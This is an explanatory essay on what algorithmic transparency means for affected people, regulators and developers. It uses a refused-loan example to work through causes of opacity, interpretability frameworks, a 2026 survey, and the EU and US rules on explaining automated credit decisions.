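# Senses of algorithmic transparency: what users, regulators and developers each need to understand

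## What is meant by a transparent algorithm?

Algorithmic transparency is the degree to which people can find out and understand how a computer system arrives at its results. The systems at issue help decide who gets a loan, which prisoners leave jail early and what people see on social media. Calls for transparency are common. *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* (O'Shaughnessy, 2023) cites a 2019 survey in which 73 of 84 prominent strategy documents on artificial intelligence (AI) mentioned transparency or explainability. People agree much less about what a transparent system would look like, partly because they want to understand these systems for different reasons. Someone refused a loan wants to know what to do about it. A banking regulator wants to know whether the bank treats its customers lawfully, and the programmer wants to know whether the software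 works, so an answer that satisfies one of these people may be useless to the others.

Some of the confusion comes from the word "algorithm", which in computer science means a finite, step-by-step description of how to solve a class of problems. Larsson and Heintz (2020), in *Transparency in artificial intelligence*, note that writers on law and government use the word far more loosely. They cite a report on "algorithmic transparency" that lists seven matters to address, of which only one is the algorithm and the other six concern data, goals, outcomes, compliance, influence and usage. In policy debates, then, a "transparent algorithm" usually means a transparent decision-making system, including the data behind it and the organisation that acts on its output.

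### Where the phrase came from

Officials and campaigners were using the phrase "algorithmic transparency" in 2015, though some accounts date it to 2016 and to research on automation in journalism. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced a new research office on 23 March 2015, according to *FTC Forms Office of Technology Research and Investigation* (2015), a notice from the law firm Hunton. The FTC announcement lists "algorithmic transparency" among the office's subjects, alongside smart homes and emerging payment methods, but does not define it. A few weeks later Computerworld quoted the FTC's chief technologist, Ashkan Soltani, as saying that the agency had "very little insight as to how these algorithms operate". EPIC (2017), a Washington privacy group, also dates its international campaign for algorithmic transparency to 2015. Its president, Marc Rotenberg, told UNESCO that year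 that knowledge of the algorithm was "a fundamental human right".

The ideas behind the phrase are older. *AI and transparency* (Aula and Erkkilä, 2024) traces the political ideal of transparency to the Enlightenment belief that citizens should be able to scrutinise their rulers, and to a 1766 Swedish law on public access to state information. From the 1980s, programmers in the free software movement argued that source code, the human-readable text of a program, should be public too.

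The worry about computers judging individuals developed around consumer credit. *An Examination of the Conceptual Issues Involved in Developing Credit Scoring Models* (1981), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, describes how lenders' scoring methods had grown over the previous ten years from fairly crude measures of risk into sophisticated statistical systems. The most widely used technique, multiple discriminant analysis, looks for the weighted combination of facts about past borrowers that best separates those who repaid from those who did not. Critics in the 1970s objected, much as critics of machine learning do today, that such scores relied on accidental correlations, reproduced existing bias and subjected applicants to criteria that seemed arbitrary.

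Congress was legislating on credit discrimination in the same years, and passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1974. According to a White House file now in the Ford Library (1976), a bill to amend the Act required creditors to give rejected applicants a statement of specific reasons if they asked for one. O'Shaughnessy finds that this requirement was meant to teach applicants how to improve their credit or correct mistakes, and to discourage creditors from discriminating, since they would know they had to explain their refusals.

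It is less clear how far lawmakers had computers in mind. O'Shaughnessy holds that they wrote the rules long before algorithms became widespread in credit. But the FTC has described the 1974 act and the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 as laws that "address automated decision-making", and says financial firms have applied them to machine-based lending models for decades. The Chicago paper shows that statistical scoring was at least developing quickly while Congress was at work. The duty to give reasons fell on the creditor, whether a clerk or a computer did the calculations, so its wording could be applied to later technology without much difficulty. Whether lenders using that technology can meet the duty is a harder question.

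### Rules, models and parameters

A bank that wants a computer to judge loan applications can go about it in two ways.

A lender can have someone write its policy into a program as explicit rules, such as "refuse if debt payments exceed 35% of income". The program's decisions follow from those rules. This is a rule-based, or symbolic, system. It is called symbolic because it works with symbols for things that people already have words for, such as income, debt and refusal. A person chose the figure of 35% and can presumably explain why.

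The other way is to start from records of past borrowers. The builder picks a general formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, and a procedure automatically changes them until the formula's output fits the records. This process is called training, and the finished formula is called a model. A program whose behaviour depends on numbers found this way is a numerical, or trained, system.

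*Closed-Loop View of the Regulation of AI* (2022) describes a credit scorecard in which one line multiplies an applicant's average default rate (how often they have failed to repay) by −8.17, so a higher rate lowers the score. The number comes from logistic regression, a standard statistical method for estimating the chance of a yes-or-no outcome, and was not chosen by a loan officer. The default rates that follow one round of lending become training data for the next, so the scorecard can change without anyone rewriting a policy.

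Machine learning involves two algorithms, the training procedure and the model it produces. Even if a bank published all of its training code, an outsider would still not know how the model treats a given applicant, because that also depends on the data. Larsson and Heintz make this point about discrimination. They say that programmers rarely intend it, and that a code review is very unlikely to reveal a harmful pattern that arises from the interaction between algorithm and data.

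Trained systems differ greatly in how easily a person can understand them. A person can read through a ten-line scorecard, even though its numbers came from training. A neural network, by contrast, passes its inputs through successive layers of simple calculations and may have millions or billions of parameters. A single parameter in the middle of such a network does not usually represent anything a loan officer could name.

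Opacity, the absence of transparency, can come from secrecy, the audience's lack of expertise or the system's complexity. Even a simple scorecard is opaque to a bank's customers if the bank keeps it secret.

### Three audiences and what they want to do

Kemper and Kolkman (2018), in *Transparent to whom*, complain that writers on the subject say little about whom algorithms should be transparent to. They argue that holding an algorithm to account requires a critical audience, meaning people able and willing to examine it. Aula and Erkkilä observe that developers, users, regulators and the general public come to AI systems for different reasons and need different things from transparency.

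The most useful way to separate the audiences is by what each wants to do with its understanding. *Challenges for Transparency* (Weller, 2017) lists eight aims that transparency can serve, and most belong to one of three groups.

Transparency to users means that lay people who use a system, or are affected by its decisions, can understand why it reached a particular decision. They need to understand this well enough to check that the system worked properly, and to contest the decision or act on it, for example by paying off a debt before applying again. The explanation has to be in terms they can use, which takes work. The Tow Center's *Transparency*, a chapter on algorithms written for journalists, notes that an organisation can make data transparent by publishing a spreadsheet with a guide to its contents, but that an algorithm takes far more effort to describe and to follow.

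Transparency to regulators means that an outside authority, auditor or court can inspect and test a system well enough to judge whether it meets a standard. Weller mentions the investigation of a crash by a self-driving car, where an expert might have to trace the decision step by step through stored data. Often, though, the standard concerns a pattern across thousands of decisions, which an applicant could not test using only her own refusal letter. *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models* (2022) proposes a method for lenders and their supervisors that tests statistically whether the evidence contradicts the hypothesis that a model is fair, then looks for the factors behind any unfair result.

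A system is transparent to its developers when they can explain why it behaves as it does, predict what it will do and fix it when it goes wrong. Weller cites an image classifier that reliably told wolves from huskies in tests but may have been relying on the snow in the background. Test scores alone would not reveal this, but a developer who discovers it can predict that the classifier will do badly with a wolf on grass, and can look for better training pictures.

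Weller's remaining aims are more awkward because the audience of an explanation may not be its beneficiary. He observes that a company may explain a decision mainly for its own benefit, to keep a customer comfortable or steer her towards a purchase. This is a good reason to define transparency by what people can do with it. A customer who feels reassured but can neither contest the decision nor act on it has gained nothing that transparency is meant to provide.

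Understanding an algorithm is also not always the most direct way to achieve the goal of transparency. Weller suggests that society may come to accept self-driving cars because of safety tests, without fully understanding how they work, as it accepts aircraft autopilots. That argument has some force for a regulator who judges safety by accident rates, but much less for a person who wants to know why a bank turned her down.

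The word "user" is also ambiguous. It can mean the person who operates a system or the person whom the system decides about, and these are often different people. Weller's example of a typical user is an Amazon shopper, who fills both roles. But he also lists credit approval and criminal sentencing among the decisions that a "user" may want to challenge. In many US states, judges receive a score from a commercial program called COMPAS that estimates whether a prisoner will offend again. The judge operates the system, or at least reads its output, while the prisoner is affected by the decision. Weller says that the prisoner should have at least the kind of transparency that he assigns to users.

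The people who use a system and the people it is used to judge need to know different things. A judge or loan officer needs to know when to trust the score and when to overrule it. The prisoner or applicant, who may never see the screen, needs to know what counted against them and whether it was true. "Affected person" is the clearer term for someone a system makes or shapes a decision about, whether or not they operate it.

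Another party is the organisation that uses the system, which Weller calls the deployer. A bank, for example, may have bought its software from another firm and know little about how it works. The bank then owes explanations to its customers and its supervisor, but depends on that firm to explain the software. EPIC warned a Senate committee in 2017 that many organisations were making decisions with opaque techniques they did not understand.

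### One refused loan

In an invented case, a woman applies to her bank for a loan. She earns 2,400 euros a month, pays 900 euros a month on existing debts and has been in her job for 8 months. The bank's program has only one rule, which is to refuse anyone whose debt payments exceed 35% of income. Hers are 37.5% of her income. The limit for her would be 840 euros a month, and she is 60 euros over it, so the bank refuses her.

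She wants to know why the bank refused her, whether its figures are right, and what she would have to change. She can answer all three questions from the rule and her own bank statements. If the 900 euros include a loan that she finished paying off last month, she has grounds to object.

To assess the policy, the supervisor needs to know whether the bank applies the rule to everyone, whether 35% is a sensible and lawful limit, and whether the bank can justify the rule if it turns away some groups far more often than others. The supervisor can read the rule in a few seconds but needs the record of past decisions to see its effects.

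The programmer asks whether the code does what the policy intends. For example, the programmer may need to know whether an applicant at exactly 35% should pass, whether rent counts as a debt payment, and what happens when someone enters an income of zero, so that the percentage can't be calculated. The programmer fixes a mistake by editing a line and testing it.

Now suppose a trained network made the decision. It took in her income, her debts, her 8 months in the job and perhaps several dozen other facts, and produced a score below the bank's cut-off. The network may not contain a 35% limit at all.

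She still wants to know why, but she can no longer look the answer up. Her time in the job had no bearing on the outcome under the rule, but now it might. O'Shaughnessy notes that the US credit regulations include "length of employment" among their sample reasons for refusal. She can't tell whether cutting her debt payments by 60 euros would be enough, or whether it would make no difference until she had been employed for a year. If the bank does give her a reason, she will then want to know whether that reason actually lowered her score.

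The supervisor has no rule to read and must rely more heavily on tests, such as comparing the scores of two applications that differ in only one detail. The supervisor also needs to know which past borrowers supplied the training data and whether the bank has retrained the model since testing it last year.

The change is greatest for the programmer, who used to check whether the code matched the policy. Now the code may be faultless and the decision still bad, so the programmer needs to understand why training produced a model that refuses a particular applicant, and who else it will refuse. If the refusal was a mistake, the programmer can't correct it by editing a line of code, because no line is specific to that applicant. The programmer can change the data, retrain the network and then check whether the new version has started to make mistakes about other people.

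## How do the senses of transparency differ, and does one bring the others?

A bank's programmer can read every number in a trained network and still not know why it refused an applicant. The applicant doesn't know either, because the bank hasn't shown her the numbers and she probably couldn't interpret them if it did. The network is opaque to them for different reasons, so a remedy that helps one may do nothing for the other.

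### Why a system is opaque

In *How the machine 'thinks'* (2016), Jenna Burrell distinguished opacity caused by secrecy, by technical illiteracy, and by the scale and character of machine learning. Her examples include an email spam filter and a neural network that reads handwritten digits.

A company has reason to keep its spam filter secret, because competitors could copy a published filter and spammers could reword their messages to get past it. *What's happening inside the black box?* (2016), a Philosophical Disquisitions blog post summarising Burrell's paper, attributes Google's secrecy about PageRank, its method of ranking web pages, to the same two motives.

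Even if the company published the filter's code, most people who use email couldn't read it. Burrell points out that writing for a computer takes "a special exactness, formality and completeness" that people don't need when they write to each other. Even a short, tidy program is opaque to someone who has never learned a programming language.

Burrell's remaining category covers systems that even experts with full access can't follow. Large programs can fall into it when big teams assemble them from older code and connect them to other programs. Machine learning adds to the difficulty, according to Burrell, because the data can include billions or trillions of examples with thousands of properties, and a model's rules change during training. The resulting model may also work little like human reasoning. A person might recognise a 9 by the loop at the top and the stroke below it, but Burrell's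 digit-reading network doesn't break the task down this way.

Each cause needs a different remedy. Philosophical Disquisitions considers secrecy the easiest to address, because people created it and can end it, although powerful interests would resist. A compromise is to let auditors examine a system in confidence. The post suggests addressing illiteracy through programming lessons in schools and specialist journalists who can explain the technology. It sees no remedy for complexity except to redesign the system.

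### The same cause, different audiences

Burrell classifies opacity by its cause. Knowing the cause isn't enough to tell who finds a system opaque, because each cause can affect users, regulators and developers, as the loan example shows.

| Cause of opacity | Affected person | Regulator or court | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | The bank won't tell her which rule it applied. | The bank cites trade secrets and withholds its code and records. | The bank's programmers build on another firm's model, and that firm won't disclose its training data. |
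| Lack of expertise | She has the formula but can't read it. | The supervisor has the model but no staff who can test it. | A new programmer takes over a model that relies on statistics he never studied. |
| Complexity | Nobody can give her a short and accurate reason. | Tests show how the model treats sample applications, but there is no written rule to compare with the law. | The programmer can read every parameter but can't say why the model refused her. |

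Solving one of these problems often leaves the others. If a court orders the bank to show its model to an auditor, secrecy no longer hinders the supervisor, but the applicant knows no more than before. If the bank publishes the model, it is no longer secret from anyone, but most customers lack the expertise to understand it.

In 2009, the philosopher Paul Humphreys defined a process as opaque to a particular person at a particular time if that person doesn't then know everything relevant to understanding it. A bank's model can therefore become less opaque to a supervisor after the bank hands over its records. Humphreys also described some computations as too fast for people to follow. Creel (2020), in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, replies that speed is irrelevant, since even the simplest calculation on a modern computer is too fast to watch, but people can examine the record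 afterwards.

Humphreys's definition is hard to meet, because hardly anyone knows everything relevant about a large program. It also doesn't specify what is relevant. Vaassen (2022), in *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy*, proposes a less demanding definition, under which a system is transparent to someone to the extent that she is in a position to grasp what causes its outcomes. A factor counts as a cause if changing it alone would change the outcome or its likelihood. For example, if a candidate would have got the job with better references, her weak references explain the rejection, and she doesn't need to know how the software stores information about references. Vaassen compares this to a volume control, which people can understand without knowing the circuitry.

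Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, observes that opacity can mean either a property of an AI system or the situation of the people trying to understand it. The choice between these definitions matters less than it may seem, because even if we start from a property of the system, such as a network's number of parameters, whether there are too many to follow depends on who is trying to follow them and for what purpose.

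### What there is to understand

Even an expert with full access might understand some aspects of a system and not others. Zachary Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) distinguishes transparency of the whole model, of its parts and of the procedure that trained it.

Lipton calls a model simulatable if a person can work through every calculation from the input and parameters in a reasonable time. The 35% rule easily meets this definition. A model is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. A scorecard with 500 lines might be too long to work through by hand, but a loan officer could still make sense of any single line.

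Lipton uses "algorithmic transparency" only for transparency of the training procedure, a much narrower meaning than campaigners give the phrase. This transparency varies between models. Creel notes that researchers have formal guarantees about what a perceptron, a very simple early neural network, can learn, but that such results rarely apply to modern deep networks.

Later writers sometimes use Lipton's terms with different meanings. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) applies "algorithmic transparency" to models whose mathematical path from input to output is open to scrutiny, a definition that concerns the finished model and not its training. A large network with published weights might qualify, since anyone can check the arithmetic. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) treats the three properties as levels, so that any simulatable model is also decomposable and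 algorithmically transparent. This doesn't follow from Lipton's definition of simulatability. A person could work through a three-line formula whose inputs are labelled only "feature 17" and "feature 42" and get the right score without knowing what those features represent.

Creel, a philosopher of science, divides the subject differently. She sets aside secrecy and lack of expertise, and asks what can still puzzle skilled people who build or use complex software.

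- **Functional transparency** is knowledge of the algorithm, meaning the high-level rules by which the system turns inputs into outputs.
- **Structural transparency** is knowledge of how the code carries out that algorithm.
- **Run transparency** is knowledge of what happened on a particular occasion, with particular data on a particular machine.

Climate models lack functional transparency. Scientists assemble them from smaller models of clouds, oceans, ice and vegetation, and add patches to make the pieces work together. A patch may have no scientific rationale except that it makes the program run. The model may appear to follow a tidy set of rules even though the patches have changed what it does. Run transparency matters for telescopes carried by balloons because cosmic rays can change their stored data. Someone who studied only the algorithm and the code would struggle to find the resulting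 errors.

Creel also objects that following one calculation from start to finish, as Lipton's test seems to allow, isn't the same as understanding a model. The easiest path to trace might be the one that immediately produces an error message. Predicting how the system will treat other inputs requires knowing how its parts fit together. This may not matter to the applicant, who is interested in one path, but the supervisor and the programmer are responsible for all of them.

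In *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (2018), Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas distinguish inscrutable models, which people can't follow, from non-intuitive ones, which rely on relationships that don't make sense to people. The second problem can remain after people understand how a model works. Suppose a short scorecard deducts points from anyone who applies for a loan after midnight. Everyone can read the rule, and the programmer can predict its effects and delete it, but there may be nobody who can explain why the time of an application should matter. Critics of credit scoring in the 1970s had a similar complaint about accidental correlations. A regulator who must judge whether a criterion is justified needs to know why it should matter, and a full description of the model won't explain that.

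### Transparent in one sense only

Some companies publish the weights of their neural networks, so anyone can download and inspect the whole finished model. This doesn't mean that anyone understands it, including the people who made it. Creel considers someone who has a network's weights and an image to feed into it. For a smaller network, that person could trace the response of each artificial neuron, layer by layer, and work out how the network will classify the image. They would still not know why the classification succeeded or how much each neuron contributed. Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford make a broader version of this point in *Seeing without knowing*, where they question the habit of assuming that people who can see a system can also know how it works and govern it.

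Conversely, if the bank applies its 35% rule in secret, its programmer understands the system completely, but the applicant and the supervisor know nothing about it. Spain's government created the same situation by withholding the source code of BOSCO, a program that checks who qualifies for a discount on electricity bills.

Outsiders can also discover things that developers don't know. Cosmologists on the Dark Energy Survey ran the same model through two widely used software packages and compared the results. According to Creel, the comparison uncovered coding errors previously unknown in the field. A banking supervisor could do something similar by sending identical applications to several lenders' models and investigating where the answers differ.

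Other faults come from the data, such as discrimination that a code review is unlikely to reveal. Creel's example is a score that uses previous arrests to estimate whether someone will offend again. If police are more likely to arrest members of one racial group for the same conduct, the score carries that bias into sentencing, and nobody can identify the problem without knowing how the data was produced and how the program uses it. A developer who received the arrest records as a finished file might know less than a court about how they were produced.

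### Where one sense depends on another

This independence has one important exception. If the developers can't establish why the model refused an applicant, even with the weights, the training data and the freedom to run any test they like, the loan officer can't either, and a letter that states a reason anyway is a guess. A supervisor or court that asks the bank for the reason is no better off. The dependence runs only one way, because developers who understand a model completely may work for a bank that keeps it secret, or may explain it in terms that customers can't follow.

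"Developers" in this argument has to include anyone with the same access, because outside experts may work out something that the makers missed. That is one hope behind research on how neural networks work internally. But the reason has to be found before it can be passed on to others.

Developers who can't describe a network's calculations in human terms can sometimes still tell an applicant what would have changed the decision, provided they can run the model. For example, they can enter the application again with 60 euros less in monthly debt payments and see whether the result changes. On Vaassen's account this would be a causal explanation of why the model made its decision, even though the mechanism remains obscure. But a model with only 30 yes-or-no inputs has more than a billion possible applications, so testers can try very few of them, and a change that works for one applicant might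 not work for another.

The argument doesn't require developers to account for every parameter, either. Vaassen discusses the objection that critics hold computers to a higher standard than people. When a hiring committee tells a candidate that her references were unconvincing, nobody expects it to describe what happened in its members' brains. An explanation of a model can be just as coarse if it is accurate. Weller calls an explanation faithful when it conveys a true understanding without hiding important details, and he thinks nobody has yet solved how to test for this. He also notes that a more faithful explanation may be harder for its audience to understand.

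Even when no reason is available, the bank can tell the applicant that it used a model and show her the facts it entered about her. It can also describe the training data and report how often approved borrowers failed to repay and how refusal rates differ between groups. If her details contain a mistake, she can object even if no one understands the network. The supervisor can use error rates to decide whether the bank should keep using the model.

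Vaassen accepts that an opaque system could in principle be reliable, fair and trusted, and that a second decision-maker could check its results. He objects that the people it makes decisions about would still not know how to get a different result next time. A bank that used such a system couldn't make up for this by publishing more statistics.

### Do the audiences want different things?

In *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?*, Smith, Chopra and colleagues (2026) surveyed 400 people between October 2025 and April 2026 about what they want from transparency in generative AI. The respondents were 250 end users, 94 builders (technical developers and product staff) and 56 policymakers, including advisers on AI regulation.

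Respondents rated the importance of 13 features on a five-point scale. Six were features people might see while using a system, such as sources, plain-language explanations and an indication of the system's confidence in an answer. The other seven concerned governance and included independent audits, information on training data and ways to seek redress. Respondents also said whether a tool they had used recently or used regularly offered each feature. To calculate the gap between importance and availability, the researchers rescaled the importance ratings to 0–100 and subtracted the percentage who said the feature was available, excluding those who didn't know. If a feature had an importance of 80 and half of those who answered yes or no said they had it, the gap would be 30 points.

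| | End users | Builders | Policymakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average importance (0–100) | 82 | 84 | 83 |
| Average availability | 47% | 65% | 60% |
| Average gap in points | 35–36 | 17–19 | 22–23 |
| Current practice reflects their needs very well | 28% | 53% | 49% |
| Aware of model cards | 32% | 76% | 70% |

The table shows ranges because the paper gives slightly different average gaps in different places. The groups gave the features almost the same importance ratings, so nearly all of the difference in their gaps comes from availability. End users had their largest gap, 55 points, for indications of confidence. Builders and policymakers had gaps of about 30 points for that feature.

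The groups largely agreed on what transparency is for. Each ranked protecting privacy and sensitive information among its top two goals. The other goal was safe, secure and reliable systems for end users and policymakers, and fairness for builders. All three groups said accuracy and privacy matter most when they use these tools themselves. But builders were more likely than end users to want to understand how a system works, and policymakers were the most concerned with knowing whether AI had produced something.

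These answers fit better with the view that users, regulators and developers share broad aims but need different information to pursue them than with the view that each group means something different by transparency. Smith and colleagues found some evidence for this when they varied the task. All respondents first considered a chatbot's answer to a question about the magnetic north pole, and all three groups most often chose sources, an explanation and a confidence rating as useful additions. When end users then considered an answer about a long headache, the share who wanted a statement of what the system should not be used for rose from 12% to 44%. When builders had to choose a model for a product, the share who picked at least one governance feature rose from 56% to 77%. Policymakers showed no such shift, but their second task was again to assess a chatbot's answer, not to make a regulatory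 decision.

Respondents may have agreed on goals partly because the questionnaire had them choose up to two from a fixed list. Broad goals such as privacy and safety are also easy to agree on. A builder and a policymaker can both want a safe system, even though the builder needs to find a fault in it and the policymaker needs proof that it meets a standard.

The gaps are also hard to interpret. They depend on what people believe is available, and each is a rating minus a percentage, so a gap of 35 has no obvious meaning except in comparison with other gaps. Builders and end users may differ because builders use better-documented tools, or because they are better at finding the same information. The figures on model cards, documents in which developers describe a model and its limitations, suggest that the second explanation is at least part of the reason. For several governance features,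 a large share of respondents could not answer, including 121 of the 400 on independent audits.

The sample is also not representative. The researchers recruited 290 respondents through Prolific, which pays people to take part in studies, and the rest through professional networks. All spoke English, about two-thirds were under 35, and 68% lived in either the United States or South Africa. Only 12 came from the poorest group of countries in the study. There were 56 policymakers, so even in a random sample their figure of 49% would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. The small difference between policymakers and builders therefore means little, but the contrast between end users and builders is large enough to take more seriously.

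All the end users operated the tools themselves. Smith and colleagues did not set out to survey people whom a system had refused a loan or scored for a judge. Those people may care less about sources and confidence ratings than about how to get a decision changed.

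## What must a person affected by a decision be told?

The woman whose bank refused her a loan wanted to know why, whether the bank's figures were right, and what she would have to change. In the European Union, her right to an answer comes mainly from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. Lawyers disagreed for years about how much it requires a bank to tell her, and the EU's Court of Justice only began to settle the question in 2023.

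### "Meaningful information about the logic involved"

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that a computer makes alone, if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. A company may still automate such a decision if it needs to do so for a contract with the person, if the law allows it, or if the person has explicitly consented. A company that relies on the contract or on consent must let the person ask for a human to intervene, express their view and contest the decision.

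Articles 13, 14 and 15 all require the company, in the same words, to tell people that it makes decisions of this kind, give them "meaningful information about the logic involved", and describe the significance and likely consequences for them. Article 13 applies when a bank collects data from the applicant herself, such as on an application form, and Article 14 when it gets the data elsewhere, such as from a credit agency. Article 15 lets her ask for the information later, including after a refusal. The bank then has a month to reply, or up to three months if the request is complex.

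Only Recital 71 mentions an explanation of an individual decision, and it is part of the law's preamble, which helps courts interpret these articles but doesn't create duties of its own. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi, in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (2017), concluded that the GDPR gave people a more limited right to be informed. They argued that a notice given before a decision can only describe how the system works in general, and that Article 15 should be read the same way because it repeats the wording of the other two. On this reading, the bank would only have to tell the woman that it considers income, debts and employment.

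This reading leaves her with a right to contest a decision but nothing to base her objection on. Some courts had gone further before the Court of Justice took up the question. On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal largely granted requests from drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola, who wanted to know how the companies' algorithms worked. Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit* ("explain it to me one more time"), says these rulings have major consequences for the disputed right to an explanation.

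### Two rulings on credit scores

The Court of Justice first had to decide who owed the explanation. A lender in Germany had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, the country's best-known credit agency. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA outlined its method but withheld the details as a trade secret, and argued that it only supplied scores and the lender made the decision.

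In its judgment of 7 December 2023 (case C-634/21), the Court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to sign a contract. Otherwise, SCHUFA would owe applicants nothing because it hadn't made the decision, and the lender couldn't explain a calculation it had never seen. The ruling brings credit agencies within Article 22 but leaves open how heavily a lender must rely on a score before the agency becomes responsible.

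On 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22, the Court considered what the explanation must contain. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer, CK, a contract for 10 euros a month, basing its decision on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a post on a legal blog, her credit score was good, which made the refusal harder to understand.

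CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, and an Austrian court eventually found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR because it had neither given her meaningful information about the logic of its automated credit scoring nor properly explained why it couldn't. According to Inventa's *Balancing access and trade secrets in automated credit-scoring*, the dispute continued when the City Council of Vienna had to enforce the ruling, and Dun & Bradstreet offered only limited explanations. The court dealing with enforcement then asked the Court of Justice what the company had to do in practice.

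The Court of Justice of the European Union answered that the company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to CK's data, in a passage quoted by the German data protection blog datenschutz notizen. The word "actually" ties the explanation to what happened to this customer's data, so a general description of how credit scoring works is not enough. According to the court's press release on the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), she must be able to understand which of her data the company used and how it used them.

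The Court also held that a company doesn't meet this duty merely by handing over its algorithm, because an algorithm is not a concise and intelligible explanation. For example, a letter stating that the credit scorecard multiplies an applicant's average default rate by −8.17 would be accurate, but few customers could tell from it whether they had been close to approval or what had counted against them most. The Court suggested that it could be appropriate to tell people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result, but didn't make this compulsory. An example of such a counterfactual explanation is "we would have approved your application if your monthly debt payments had been 60 euros lower".

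Dun & Bradstreet had also claimed that its method was a trade secret. The Court held that a company that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets, or other people's data, must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on each side and decides how much the customer may see. The Court also ruled out national laws that, like Austria's data protection act, exclude access as a general rule whenever trade secrets are at stake.

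A court might therefore study the whole formula in confidence and then let the company give the customer a much shorter account. She can contest the decision without the formula as long as the shorter account is accurate, but she has to rely on the court or authority to check that.

### When a person makes the final decision

Article 22 covers only decisions that a computer makes alone. If a loan officer looks at the score and then refuses the application, the bank can argue that the article doesn't apply. But National Law Review's *Automated Decision-Making* (2026) advises companies that a nominal review, or routine approval of whatever the system recommends, is unlikely to count as meaningful human intervention. Some officers do weigh the score against other evidence, and their applicants may find it just as hard to learn how it affected the decision.

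Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies to decisions based on the output of most of the systems that the Act's Annex III classes as high-risk, including software for assessing creditworthiness and selecting job applicants. If such a decision significantly affects someone in a way that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the process and the main elements of the decision. The organisation that used the system must provide them, so a bank can't send her to the firm that sold it the software. The article applies only where EU law doesn't already give her the same right.

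Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. The EU has since postponed the requirements for Annex III systems, until 2 December 2027 according to National Law Review. Article 86 is in a different chapter of the Act from most of those requirements, so a lawyer could argue that the delay doesn't affect it. But the right depends on the high-risk category, so an applicant would be unwise to count on it before December 2027.

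The United States took a different approach to credit long before either law. A US lender that refuses an application must send an adverse-action notice, normally within 30 days of receiving the completed application. The notice must either give the specific reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. This duty applies however the lender reached its decision, so it doesn't matter whether the process was fully automated.

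Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires the reasons a lender gives to be specific and to be the principal ones. A lender can't simply write that the applicant failed to reach the required score. The regulation's sample form lists common reasons. The official commentary suggests that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help an applicant, and says that a lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against someone.

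Suppose the bank in the loan example were American and its network had refused the woman. Its notice could give "length of employment" as a reason. She would then know which fact to check, and if the bank had recorded 8 months instead of 8 years, she could correct the error. But the bank wouldn't have to tell her how long would have been enough, or whether she could have qualified by paying off some debt instead. A list of reasons is easy to produce and read, but it also makes it easy for a lender to pick the entry that sounds most plausible, although the rules require the reasons that actually led to the refusal.

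The EU rules require more, since a company has to connect the applicant's data with the result. They are much less specific about what a finished explanation should look like, and the Dutch data protection authority has tried to fill that gap.

### The Dutch draft guidance

In April 2026 the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, published draft guidance, "The right to an explanation in automated decision-making", and invited comments until 26 May. The final guidance was due later in the year, according to *The Right to an Explanation in Automated Decision Making*, CPDP's notice for a workshop where the authority discussed the draft. No final version appears to have come out yet, so companies have only the authority's provisional view, and the courts could disagree with it.

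The authority distinguishes a general explanation from a specific one. Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026), a law firm's summary, says the general explanation describes the whole process, including the kinds of personal data the system may use and the overall weight of each factor. A company should always provide it without being asked, usually before making a decision. An applicant might, for example, read it next to the application form.

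The specific explanation covers one person's result, and a company gives it on request. It has to include the personal data used as factors, their weight in this decision, and any intermediate steps, such as a score or category the system assigned to the person. It also has to make clear how the data relate to the outcome. The bank with the 35% rule could easily write this explanation by stating the income and debt payments it used, the percentage they came to, and the limit.

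Whether a company can write such a letter depends on its model. PPC Land (2026), a digital marketing news site, reports that the authority places models on a spectrum from insightful to opaque.

| Position on the spectrum | Examples | What the company can explain |
|---|---|---|
| Insightful | A few rules, a small regression model, a small decision tree | A person can follow the steps from input to output. |
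| To be made transparent | Many rules, a regression with many variables, a large decision tree; sometimes a neural network | Additional techniques can show part of how the result came about. |
| Opaque | Systems with no consistent relationship between input and output, often with a large number of factors | No technique yet appears to give a sufficient explanation. |

The authority illustrates the insightful end with a model of house prices in Groningen, which starts at 100,000 euros and adds 5,000 for every square metre. A home of 80 square metres would therefore cost 500,000 euros. The model is easy to understand because it is linear (equal changes in size always produce equal changes in price), it is monotone (a larger home never costs less), and it has very few factors that could interact.

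These properties work better as guides than as strict tests. The bank's 35% rule isn't linear, because an applicant can pay off 59 euros of her monthly debts without any effect and then gain approval with one more euro. Yet the rule is easy to explain, and the authority counts small sets of rules as insightful. Monotonicity matters more to someone who wants a different result. If a model gave higher scores for time in a job up to two years and lower ones after that, an applicant who was told only "length of employment" wouldn't know whether to wait.

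For models in the middle of the spectrum, the authority discusses methods that estimate how much each factor contributed to a result, including the widely used SHAP and LIME, and methods that look for counterfactuals. It cites an interdisciplinary study that found that none of the available techniques yet explains a decision completely enough for the person concerned, and it tells companies that they may have to add information.

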